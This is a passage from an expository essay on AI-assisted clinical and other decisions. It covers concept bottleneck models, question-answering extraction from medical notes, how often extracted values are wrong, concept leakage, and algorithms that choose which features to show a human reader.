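In quantities-only support, a person takes the place of *f*. The choice between independent and sequential training then no longer matters, because *g* learns from the concept labels alone in both, so the display is the same.

Joint training is a poor choice when a person will read the concept values, because it lets *g* shift them in whatever way helps *f*, and the reader can't decode the shifts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that a jointly trained model with a single concept predicted the outcome much better than that concept's true value could, so the model's value for the concept also carried other information, a problem known as leakage.

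The person does without the weights that *f* learned from thousands of cases, and without its consistency. The evidence on clinical and mechanical prediction suggests that this loss can be large. She also lacks what a sequentially trained *f* learns about the errors of *g*. If *g* often mistakes shadows for bone spurs, such an *f* will tend to give the predicted spurs less weight. A radiologist has learned what spurs mean from the ones she has seen herself, so she is like an independently trained *f*. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, but *f* has to work with noisy predictions after learning from clean labels. Displaying the error rate of each concept could reduce this problem for the radiologist.

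The radiologist keeps the named values and can still correct them. She can also look at the X-ray itself, whereas *f* receives only the named values. For tasks where the list of concepts is incomplete, Koh and colleagues consider adding a direct link from the image to the outcome, which they call a side channel. With this link, changing one concept in the model may not isolate its effect, because the outcome may also reflect the same concept through the side channel. Radiologists routinely look at the image, which lets them use signs missing from the list.

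Designers can also keep part of the last step. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) gave people six features of a house, such as its age and location, and asked whether its price was low, medium or high. One version of the display hid the model's prediction but showed how strongly each feature counted for or against each price range. To measure this, the system calculated how many times more common the feature's value is among houses in that price range than among the others. The logarithm of this ratio is the "weight of evidence" shown to people. The ratio works like *K*, the strength of the doctor's evidence in the earlier formula.

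Suppose that 40% of high-priced houses are less than ten years old, but only 10% of the others are. The ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.4, so a recent building date counts in favour of a high price. A negative weight would count against it. The display shows almost everything in *f* except the total. Because the three price ranges were equally common in the data, a user could work out which one the model would predict by adding up the weights for each range.

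### The cost of concepts

Concept labels are the main expense of a bottleneck model. The knee dataset contains 36,369 data points, so ten concepts require more than 360,000 grades on top of the overall grades. Koh and colleagues used grades radiologists had already assigned for a research project. They point out that when a doctor already has to look at each image, asking for a few more grades may be cheaper than finding new patients. On the knee dataset, a sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network.

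The attribute labels for the birds were unreliable, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the majority label. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as black-winged. This helps *f* identify species, but it would be a poor basis for a display, because a value for "black wings" learned this way partly describes what is normal for the species instead of what is visible in the photograph. A doctor who received such a value would learn what is typical of a disease instead of what is true of her patient.

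Some recent systems use a language model to generate the concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) follows a procedure that Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023. A program prompts a language model for concepts related to each class of image, then discards any that are longer than 30 characters or nearly synonymous with another. On a standard set of images in 100 classes, the language model generated an average of 26 concepts per class, and about 17 remained after filtering. The complete list could exceed a thousand concepts, which is too many for a person to manage, though not for a classifier.

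Oikarinen and colleagues also removed the need for people to label the concepts. They used a model trained to match pictures with captions, which estimates how well each concept fits each picture. Adding a concept then takes almost no work, but no person has confirmed that the value for "long beak" depends on the beak.

### Language models that answer fixed questions

For written records, an expert can define a quantity by writing a question. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, developed a method for doing this with patients' notes:

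1. An expert writes a yes/no question, such as "Does the note record a prior fall?"
2. A program combines the question with a passage from the notes and gives both to a language model.
3. The language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, including "yes" and "no".
4. The program divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
5. A linear model takes the answers to all the questions and predicts an outcome, such as whether the patient will return to hospital within 30 days.

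If the language model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" a probability of 0.10, with the rest spread over other words, the feature's value is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. Quantities-only support would stop there and show the doctor the answers.

The language model was trained on general text and instructions, with no further training for these questions. Only the linear model needed labelled outcomes, and a display that shows only the quantities doesn't use that model. A radiologist on the team chose the questions for chest X-ray reports, such as whether the outline of the heart was normal. To check the language model's answers, the radiologist labelled 50 reports for 105 features.

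For the hospital notes, the researchers asked about the ten most common diagnosis codes and compared the answers with the codes on record. Linear models using the extracted answers generally predicted outcomes about as well as models using the recorded codes. Models that used the full vocabulary of the notes did better, so the questions missed some useful information.

When McInerney and colleagues rounded each value to a plain yes or no, the linear models became less accurate. The chance that a model ranked a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it fell by 2 to 9 percentage points, depending on the task. Displaying "prior fall: 75%" therefore keeps information that "prior fall: yes" loses, though a doctor can take the percentage literally only if it is calibrated.

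The answer to a question can also be close to a verdict. One of the features for predicting deaths in hospital was the answer to "Is the condition life-threatening?", which is almost the outcome itself. In the X-ray task, the researchers turned two of the original outcomes, including fluid around the lungs, into features on the radiologist's advice and left them out of the reported results. Anyone writing a question can turn a quantity into a score this way, perhaps without noticing.

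The language model in *CHiLL*, Flan-T5-XXL, was small enough for a hospital to run on a single graphics processor without sending records to an outside company. It could handle only short passages, so the program split the notes into at most four pieces of up to 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) and kept the highest value from any piece. Keeping the highest value works for finding out whether a patient has ever fallen, since one mention is enough, but it works badly for finding out whether she can walk unaided now, because an old note could outweigh a recent one.

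Current language models can often process a patient's whole record at once, and developers can require them to answer in a fixed format. For the question about falls, the format might have fields for the answer, the date and the supporting sentence. The doctor can then check the answer against its source in a few seconds.

The answer field also needs an option for "not recorded". The formula in *CHiLL* splits all the probability between "yes" and "no", so a note that never mentions falls can get the same low value as a note that rules them out. A doctor would ask the first patient about falls but might not ask the second.

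Adding a question now takes minutes, so of all the methods, this one takes the least work to produce a new quantity. Most of the remaining labelling work is checking the answers. If 5% of notes record a fall, somebody has to read about 1,000 notes to find 50 for testing whether the model misses falls.

### Quantities that nobody had named

A question or a list of concepts can cover only what a person or language model proposed. To find other quantities, researchers can train a model to predict an outcome from raw data and then work out which patterns it uses.

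The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan applied this approach to judges in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024). They trained an algorithm on defendants' mug shots from a county in North Carolina to predict whom the judges would jail before trial. The photographs alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions.

To find out what the algorithm had detected, Ludwig and Mullainathan used another model to generate realistic faces and alter them so the predicted chance of jail rose or fell. They showed people pairs of these faces and asked them to describe the difference. The answers suggested two traits, how well-groomed a person looked and how full the face was. Other people then rated real mug shots for these traits. Judges jailed well-groomed and full-faced defendants less often, and demographic characteristics such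 as race did not explain the pattern.

Court records supplied the outcome labels, so the main labelling cost was paying people to describe and rate faces. But the algorithm learned to predict what judges do, not whether defendants would commit crimes or miss their court dates, so the traits may be sources of error. Judges might benefit from learning that grooming influences their colleagues, but a display that rated each defendant's grooming could make the error worse.

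For text, software can do more of the naming. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, first convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct these lists while only a few of its many units are active at a time. This restriction tends to make each unit respond to one recognisable theme. A regression selects the units that best predict the outcome. For each selected unit, a language model compares texts that activate it with texts that don't and describes the difference. In data on which headlines attracted clicks, one description was that the headline mentions surprise or shock.

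The method needs outcome labels but no concept labels. The data determine which patterns matter, and the language model describes them in words. Each description is a hypothesis that researchers must test on new texts. If it passes, they can turn it into a fixed question and use a language model to answer it for any document.

Some useful patterns have no name. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns of activity in its network that corresponded to strategic ideas, and kept the ones that were unusual in human play and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and then tried new positions. All four improved, but the group was too small to show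 how large the effect is, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with the task.

The study needed no human labels for the concepts, and the grandmasters learned them from examples instead of definitions. This shifts work to the learners, who were already among the best players in the world.

### Microscope AI

The chess study resembles microscope AI, a proposal that Evan Hubinger (2020) describes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* and credits to Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. People would train a powerful model only to make predictions, examine its internal structure to learn what it had discovered, and then use that knowledge to act themselves. This is meant to be safer because a model that never chooses or carries out an action has fewer ways to cause harm.

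Quantities-only support requires the model to process every new case, whereas under microscope AI people could in principle study the model once and then work without it. That would work well for some knowledge, such as a rule a doctor can remember. In the invented example of patient types H and L, a doctor could learn from a model that a certain sign matters only in type H. It would work badly for measurement, because a doctor who understands exactly how a network outlines a ventricle would still need the network, or many minutes outlining by hand with a cursor, to measure the next one.

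The proposal also depends on tools that can extract a model's knowledge in a form people understand, and on people applying that knowledge fast enough. Where people can't, an organisation that wants to benefit from the model will be under pressure to let it make the decisions.

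## What happens when an extracted quantity is wrong?

Every method of extracting a quantity produces an estimate, but screens usually display it in the same form as a fact. "Ejection fraction: 40%" looks much like "Date of birth: 3 May 1951", although a clerk copied the date from an identity card and the percentage depends on where a neural network drew the edge of a blurred heart chamber. Readers expect some uncertainty in a risk score because it has the form of a probability, but nothing in "Prior fall: yes" indicates that it could be wrong.

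### When half of the reported findings are false

Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding, such as a bone spur on an X-ray. The extractor has a sensitivity of 90%, which means that it reports the finding for 90% of the patients who have it. Its specificity is also 90%, so it correctly reports nothing for 90% of the patients who don't. For 1,000 patients, the results are:

| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
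|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor reports it | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Extractor doesn't report it | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a finding, and an extractor is right about 90% of the patients with it and 90% of those without it. It will report the finding in 90 patients who have it and 90 who don't. Its maker can truthfully claim 90% accuracy, but when a doctor sees the finding on her screen, there is only an even chance that the patient has it. If only 2% of patients had the finding, about 84% of the reports would be false. A larger share of the same extractor's reports will therefore be false in a screening programme, where the finding is rarer, than in a specialist clinic.

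Real extractors can be this unreliable. *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction* tested language models on pathology reports without giving them worked examples. For HER2, a protein that affects which breast cancer drugs will work, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 56% to 60%, so about four in ten of its positive extractions were wrong. GPT-5 nano tended to miss values instead, finding only 62% of the true ones for the oestrogen receptor. Newer models have overtaken both of these small models, but hospitals that want cheap or local software often choose small ones.

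### A measurement near a threshold

Suppose that a model measures an ejection fraction of 37%, and that doctors consider a defibrillator below 35%. The model's errors average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 points. The true value is below 35% if the model has overestimated by more than 2 points, which is a third of a standard deviation. With no other knowledge about the patient, the probability of this is

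Φ((35 − 37) / 6) = Φ(−0.33) ≈ 0.37

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. (The match with the reading of 37 is a coincidence.) The screen puts the patient above the cut-off, but there is more than one chance in three that she belongs below it. The assumed error is not especially large, either. It amounts to an average miss of 4.8 points, whereas SonoBase and EchoCLIP missed by averages of 6.6 and 7.1 points in their published tests.

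Doctors usually have information besides the reading. If the patient came for a routine scan, in a group whose true values average 55% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a reading of 37% is more likely to be too low than too high. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the true value is below 35% then falls to about 9%. In a heart-failure clinic where the average is 35%, with the same standard deviation, the chance is about 39% for the same reading.

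A second, independent measurement that also comes out at 37% reduces the standard deviation of the average to 4.2 points, but the chance that the true ejection fraction is below 35% falls only from 37% to 32%. The cut-off itself causes some of the trouble. A risk formula that uses the ejection fraction as a continuous input gives nearly the same answer at 34% and 36%, but a person who compares the displayed number with 35% may choose a different treatment.

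### Two findings from one mistake

Suppose a display reports two findings, each a test for a disease that 10% of patients have, and each with the accuracy in the table. The odds of disease start at 1 to 9. A reported finding is nine times as common in patients with the disease (90%) as in those without it (10%), so one finding raises the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. If the errors are independent, the second finding raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. If any misreading affects both findings, so that they are always right or wrong together, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 50%.

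The difference comes from the patients without the disease. Both findings are wrong in 1% of them if the errors are independent, but in 10% if the errors are shared. Even if the second finding repeats the first in only one patient out of ten and is independent in the rest, the probability of disease drops from 90% to 83%. If it repeats the first in half of the patients, the probability drops to 63%.

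Several fields on a screen often depend on one source, so they are likely to share errors. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, on simulated English and Spanish consultations. The scribes carried interpreters' errors into the notes. One mistranslated sentence could then give an extractor both a wrong symptom and a wrong starting date, and the two entries would seem to confirm each other. A formula fitted to the extractor's output could give the second entry less weight, but a doctor would have no record of past cases from which to learn to do the same.

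### Concept leakage

A value can also mislead through leakage, where a concept in a bottleneck model carries information beyond what its name describes. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that raises its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

The knee X-rays show how large the effect can be. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, the jointly trained model with a single concept had an error of 0.44 grade points, compared with 0.80 for a model given the radiologists' true grade for that concept. Using all ten concepts reduced the joint model's error only to 0.42, so the single value already carried nearly all the useful information. Models that learned the concept separately from the outcome had errors of 0.75 and 0.79, close to the error with the true grade.

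In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that separate training only partly solves this problem. They trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. The true answer was always no, so the concepts couldn't help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network that received only the two predicted probabilities classified 69% of digits correctly as odd or even, compared with 50% for guessing.

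The explanation is that a probability reflects how far a picture lies from the boundary of the concept. A 9 might get 2% for "is a 4" and a 1 might get 0.1%. Both mean no, but the difference says something about the shape of the digit, and a second network can learn to use it. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns this into a definition:

leakage = H(*y* | *c*) − H(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

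Here *y* is the outcome, *c* the yes-or-no answer for each concept, *ĉ* the predicted probabilities, and H the remaining uncertainty about the outcome. Leakage is zero if the probabilities add no information about the outcome beyond the yes-or-no answers.

As another remedy, Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model an extra, unnamed unit to hold whatever the named concepts missed, but the unit did not reliably pick up the missing concept. They also tested a method that removes correlations between concepts, but could still predict each concept from the units meant for the others. Rounding to yes or no doesn't always work either, because a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can describe much of the data.

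For a display, joint training is probably still a more serious danger than rounding. A screen that rounds both 2% and 0.1% to "no" hides the difference between them, but after joint training, "Bone spurs: 1.6" may be partly a forecast of overall severity. When several values depend on the same forecast, their errors also coincide, as in the example with two findings.

Later remedies change the model's design. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses no trained label predictor, so the scores of two classes can differ only through concepts that belong to one class and not the other. Its proof covers the step from concept values to label, but doesn't establish that each value depends only on the feature it names.

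*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more information about the label a predicted concept carries than the concept's true value does. The standard bottleneck model scored 0.052 and a probabilistic version 0.108, in one training run each. A design called ECBM scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from the concepts. Its concepts therefore explain the label poorly, but this would not be a problem for a screen that shows only the concepts.

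*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to remove all leakage. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, which makes a model that relies only on them inaccurate. With only 22 concepts for the birds, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3%, and its concept values were about as accurate. Its training penalized errors in the predicted label that remained after every concept was set to its true value, which encouraged the model to keep using the concepts properly.

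The argument is convincing for a model that has to make the prediction itself. Leakage is less necessary when the system shows only quantities, because the doctor can look at the image for whatever the list omits. Designers could also keep the extra information in separate units, then hide those units and show the 22 named values.

### How often language models misread records

Language models' error rates vary greatly with the question. In *Dementia-R1* (2026), a clinician checked scores from three dementia scales that a model had extracted from 600 notes and found 11 errors, or 1.8%. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports accuracy above 90% for most of 60 variables in cancer records and above 95% for laboratory values. The model was less accurate on dates, which it got exactly right in 40% to 95% of cases, depending on the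 subject. Counting dates within a month of the true one as correct raised accuracy by up to 45 percentage points.

*Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and Zhang, 2026) compared models with an expert at filling in a 185-field form from each of 49 ultrasound reports of endometriosis. The best model was 86% accurate, which would leave about 26 wrong fields per report. It handled date formats and measurements better than the expert, who did better with negation and clinical terminology.

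Models invent facts and omit them. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences from clinical notes and found a 1.47% rate of invented content and a 3.45% rate of omissions. They judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published rates of invented content in medical summaries, which puts this result at the low end.

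A system with a low error rate can still make a dangerous error. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that processed video of simulated medication histories got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong. Nine were dates of birth, which a hospital's records would correct. Another was a patient's allergy to prawns, which the scribe recorded as "nil known".

Small errors also add up over a whole note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion census of 565 notes that three commercial scribe products produced from the same 142 consultations. At least one verified failure appeared in 31.3% of the notes, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone.

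The reference answers that researchers check extractions against also contain errors. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model matched 83.8% of the routine data from a radiotherapy clinic, but a manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine data was wrong. Some of the model's answers that were counted as errors were probably correct. *Artificial Intelligence Applications for Automated Data Extraction and Secondary Use*, a review of work on urological cancers, found only three studies that reported how closely their human annotators agreed.

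### Errors that differ between groups

An average error rate can hide worse results for some patients. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used the care records of 617 older people in London and made a second version of each with the gender swapped. Language models summarised both versions. For the men, Google's Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health than for the women. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

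Gemma's summaries differed mainly in what they left out. Rickman found only 18 invented medical terms across all four models in the study. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women, so the bias depends on the model. Both models date from 2024, and the study tested open-ended summaries. A fixed question such as "Does the record mention delirium?" would require an answer for both the male and female versions of a record, though the model could still answer less accurately for one of them.

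Some differences between groups of speakers arise before a language model receives any text. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites Koenecke and colleagues, who found that speech recognition made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. *Beyond Time Saved* notes that most published evaluations of scribes have covered mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward consultations, so there is little evidence on how many of these errors reach clinical notes.

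### Checking a quantity against its source

Supporters of named quantities can reply that readers can catch these errors. If the report of a fall links to the sentence it came from, a doctor can check it in seconds. A 20% risk of a hospital stay is harder to check because the stay hasn't happened yet. Even if the patient is later admitted, the score may still have been right, since one in five patients with that score should be. Testing the score takes a group of patients and a year's wait. Even among 100 patients with a score of 20%, chance makes the number of admissions vary by about 4 either way, so the hospital could not reliably tell a true risk of 20% from one of 25%. A doctor can recompute a score if its formula is public, but that checks the arithmetic and not the weights.

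In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that attached a source quotation to every value it extracted. One click opened the full note with the passage highlighted. Three doctors and a medical student each processed ten patients by hand and ten by correcting the model's values. Their median time fell from 9.4 minutes per patient by hand to 3.6 with the model, and their accuracy rose from 68% to 89%. The model alone was 69% accurate on a somewhat different set of variables, and it invented values in 1.2% of cases.

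People gained most on facts scattered over many notes, which is plausible because a typical patient has more than 270 notes. But the study was small, a single clinician supplied the correct answers, and the task was to fill a research database. A doctor who spent 3.6 minutes checking values for each of 20 patients a day would need 72 minutes.

Other reported time savings depend on how much checking took place. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, extracting data on 26 patients took 12 to 14 hours by hand and less than one hour with a model. The time with the model included only a few seconds of oversight per patient, too little to open the source of every value. In the pilot study *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians using linked summaries for heart-failure patients worked faster without losing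 accuracy.

Omissions take much more work to find than false reports. In the table of 1,000 patients, a doctor who checks the 180 reported findings removes all 90 false ones, which is two checks per error. The 10 missed findings are spread among the other 820 patients, so she would have to search 82 complete records for each one. The extractor can't link her to the sentence containing a finding it missed. Neuse and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their system, where the person checking couldn't see a value that the model had missed.

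A second model can do some of the checking, but it has similar difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues paired correct notes with flawed copies and asked language models to score them. The models scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50%. Results improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes, while another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both still missed most of the notes with omissions, but the improvement supports giving an extractor a fixed list of questions.

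Automatic checkers also raise false alarms about what an answer contains. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used one to compare a model's answers with the text of the guidelines. Only 45% to 51% of the checker's flags concerned real errors. Even so, the first drafts had 284 confirmed errors, while only 32 of the system's final answers contained an error. False alarms may therefore be acceptable when another program handles them, but a doctor who had to read every flag might soon start to ignore them.

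Some information has no field for a reader to check. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* studied clinicians' accounts of working with AI-drafted documentation. One clinician described a discharge summary that listed a patient's drugs but didn't explain why the hospital had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers. The clinician needed that explanation, and the list was already in the medication record.

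Checking an extracted quantity against its source also won't reveal errors in the source itself. If a note contains an interpreter's mistake, a doctor who opens it will find a sentence that matches the screen. An image gives her the original evidence but takes longer to check. To check an ejection fraction, she has to inspect the outline or trace the ventricle again, preferably without seeing the first result.

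Nobody has time to check everything, so checks should focus on values where an error would change the decision. If the cut-off is 35%, a measurement of 37% is worth repeating, but one of 55% rarely is. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 6 points and nothing else is known about the true value, a reading of 55% leaves less than a one in a thousand chance that the true value is below 35%. The doctor can tell these cases apart only if the display shows the typical error next to the value.

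## Which quantities should be shown, and how many?

A language model can answer hundreds of fixed questions about one patient's record, far more than a doctor can read before an appointment, let alone check, so someone has to decide which answers to show. A designer can write one list for all patients or have an algorithm choose a new list for each. The choice matters most for a doctor with private information, because it determines what she can combine that information with.

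### What readers infer from a selection

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Yifan Guo and Jann Spiess of Stanford University, presents a theory of feature lists that change from case to case. A highlighting policy is a rule that uses all the features of a case to select at most *k* to reveal, where *k* is the number the person has time to consider. The person sees the names and values of those features, estimates the rest, and acts. In the basic model, the person and the policy's designer want the same result.

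The policy can reveal or withhold a value but can't change it. Guo and Spiess count this as an advantage over free-text summaries, because the displayed facts stay correct even if a language model chooses which ones to show. The advantage is smaller for extracted covariates, because the extraction may already have introduced errors.

In the theory, a naive reader accepts the displayed values and fills in the rest as if the displayed features had been chosen at random. A sophisticated reader knows the policy for choosing them and also draws conclusions from what was left out. If a summary of a job application doesn't mention education, a naive manager assumes an average education, while a sophisticated one may infer that there was nothing remarkable to report.

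A policy that suits one reader can badly mislead the other. Guo and Spiess show this with an example, adapted here to invented patients. Each patient had 0 or 1 falls last year and spent 0 or 9 days in hospital, and all four combinations are equally common. The display has room for only one of the two numbers. It shows the falls if their sum is odd and the hospital days if it is even.

| Falls | Days in hospital | Display | Naive guess at the other number | Squared error |
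|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Days: 0 | 0.5 falls | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | Falls: 1 | 4.5 days | 20.25 |
| 0 | 9 | Falls: 0 | 4.5 days | 20.25 |
| 1 | 9 | Days: 9 | 0.5 falls | 0.25 |

A sophisticated reader makes no errors. When she sees one fall, she knows that the total is odd, so the patient spent no days in hospital. A naive reader guesses the average value of the hidden number, and her squared error averages 10.25. If the display always showed the hospital days, her squared error would average 0.25. Replacing the 9 with larger odd numbers would widen the gap without limit. Conversely, a policy that is best for naive readers may leave sophisticated readers with large errors that a cleverer policy would avoid.

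The best policy for a sophisticated reader is also hard to find. Guo and Spiess prove that the problem is NP-hard even when every feature is a yes or a no and the display reveals only one. No known method solves all such problems without computing time growing extremely fast as cases and features are added, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem is hard because the meaning of "Falls: 1" depends on which other patients get the same display, so the designer must choose all patients' displays together.

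For a naive reader, the best display can be chosen separately for each patient. With 43 features and room for up to three, a computer can try all 13,288 possible displays for a patient and keep the best. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, partly for this reason and partly because the rules for sophisticated readers tend to be as odd as the one in the table.

### Choosing features one at a time

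Trying every display is impractical for longer lists, since there are almost two billion ways to choose ten features from 43. A greedy algorithm builds the list step by step instead:

1. It starts with an empty display and calculates the loss, meaning how far a naive reader's guesses would be from the truth.
2. For each feature not yet on the display, it calculates what the loss would be if the display included it.
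3. It adds the feature that reduces the loss most.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the display has *k* features or no remaining feature would reduce the loss.

Choosing ten features from 43 this way takes at most 385 trials per case.

When the features are independent yes-or-no facts and the aim is an accurate picture of the whole case, the algorithm shows the most surprising ones. Suppose 5% of patients are allergic to penicillin and half have high blood pressure. A list that is the same for every patient would include blood pressure before the allergy, because readers are less certain whether the average patient has high blood pressure. For a patient with the allergy, the algorithm would show the allergy first, since a reader would otherwise think it only 5% likely.

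Choosing which findings to show for each patient, instead of using a fixed list, can substantially reduce the reader's error. For example, suppose a patient has 20 of 100 independent findings, each present in 20% of patients, and the reader assigns a 20% probability to each finding she isn't shown. If a fixed list shows ten findings, her squared errors on the other 90 add up to about 14.4. If the display instead shows ten findings that are present, her squared error is 0.64 on each of the ten present findings it leaves out and 0.04 on each of the 80 absent ones, for a total of 9.6. If she also knows that the algorithm goes down the list in order and shows the first ten findings that are present, she can infer that every finding it skipped is absent, and her total falls to about 8.

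The algorithm sometimes stops before the display is full because a true fact can make a reader's guesses worse. Guo and Spiess give an example with two features that never occur together. Suppose that patients with a painful knee are equally likely to have a fracture, an infection or neither, and that this patient has neither. A reader who sees nothing gives each condition a probability of one third, so her loss, the sum of her squared errors, is 0.22. If she learns from the display only that there is no infection, she raises the probability of a fracture to one half, and her loss rises to 0.25. Because neither fact helps by itself, the greedy algorithm would show nothing, even if there were room for both facts and showing both would reduce the loss to zero.

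Always showing the infection result reduces the average loss across all three kinds of patient from 0.44 to 0.17. Showing it does harm only in particular cases, which the algorithm can identify because it has information about the fracture.

### The housing simulation

Guo and Spiess tested several policies on American Housing Survey data about 1,521 owner-occupied homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. The data contain each owner's estimate of the home's market value and 43 other features, such as floor area, heating system and neighbourhood ratings. The display could reveal any of the 43 features but never the owner's estimate.

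The researchers used a formula in place of human readers. It estimated whatever the display left out, using the averages of all 44 variables and how they vary together. Half of the loss came from errors about the price and half from errors about the other features, and the researchers scaled the loss so that an empty display has a loss of 1.

| Features shown | Loss with one fixed list | Loss with a list for each home |
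|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.249 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.160 |
| All 43 | 0.236 | 0.236 |

The procedure used to choose the fixed list in the table accounts for overlap between features. A cruder procedure ranked each feature by its value alone and chose several measures of size, such as floor area, bathrooms and bedrooms. With five features, its loss was 0.631, compared with 0.473 for the list that avoided overlap. In that list, the features after floor area were the type of building and the ownership of the land.

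Showing ten features chosen for each home produced a lower loss than showing all 43. When the greedy algorithm could stop before showing all 43 features, it stopped at a median of 25, with a loss of 0.132. Guo and Spiess explain that features with little connection to the price add noise to the reader's estimate, and they compare this to the example in which an extra fact does harm.

But the greedy algorithm used each home's actual price to choose the features. At each step it picked the feature that most reduced the loss for that home, and the loss includes the gap between the reader's estimate and the actual price. A deployed system would not know that price, because estimating it is the reader's task. The fixed list also depends on prices, but only on averages over many homes, which a designer could get from past sales.

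Suppose a home is worth $500,000 because of a view that nobody recorded, while its 43 features together suggest $400,000. A reader who sees all 43 will guess about $400,000. An algorithm that knows the price can bring the reader's guess close to $500,000 by showing the large floor area and the new heating system and leaving out the small plot. She then gets the price right for the wrong reasons, and the selection has given her information that none of the features contains.

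The figure for the full display supports this reading. A reader who sees all 43 features makes errors only about the price. The features explain about half of the variation in price, and price accounts for half of the loss, so about a quarter of the loss should remain. The table's figure of 0.236 is close to that. If the reader's formula described the homes correctly, no policy that used only the 43 features could do better. An extra feature does mislead the reader about some homes, but only someone who knows the prices can tell which ones.

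One policy ignored each home's price and showed the features whose values were furthest from the average. With ten features its loss was 0.460, worse than the fixed list's 0.385. The comparison isn't decisive, because the policy also ignores correlations between features. A fairer test would let the greedy algorithm use the price predicted from all 43 features, as the paper's theoretical part does, but the published results don't include such a test. Lists tailored to each home may still beat a fixed list of the same length, but the fall from 0.385 to 0.160 overstates what a working system could achieve.

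The simulation also included a sophisticated reader, who tried to learn from which features were selected. On artificial homes generated from the reader's own model, this reduced the loss with three features from 0.271 to 0.229. On the real homes, it raised the loss from 0.249 to 0.264, probably because the model did not quite fit them. A doctor who draws conclusions from what a display omits could make the same mistake if her idea of the typical patient is slightly wrong.

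### Training a display on people's decisions

Designers can let people's decisions shape the display instead of assuming a formula for the reader. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) did this in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, using a neural network that produces displays instead of predictions. Such a network normally improves by calculating how a small change in its output would change the error, but nobody can calculate this when a person makes the decision. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate people's decisions, then adjusted the display network until this stand-in made fewer errors. People made decisions from the new displays, and the researchers retrained the stand-in on those decisions and repeated the cycle.

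One experiment used three-dimensional clouds of points that form an X or an O when seen from the right angle. The system had to find that angle from people's answers alone. After five rounds of at most 20 questions, the viewers identified every shape, but they were the researchers themselves.

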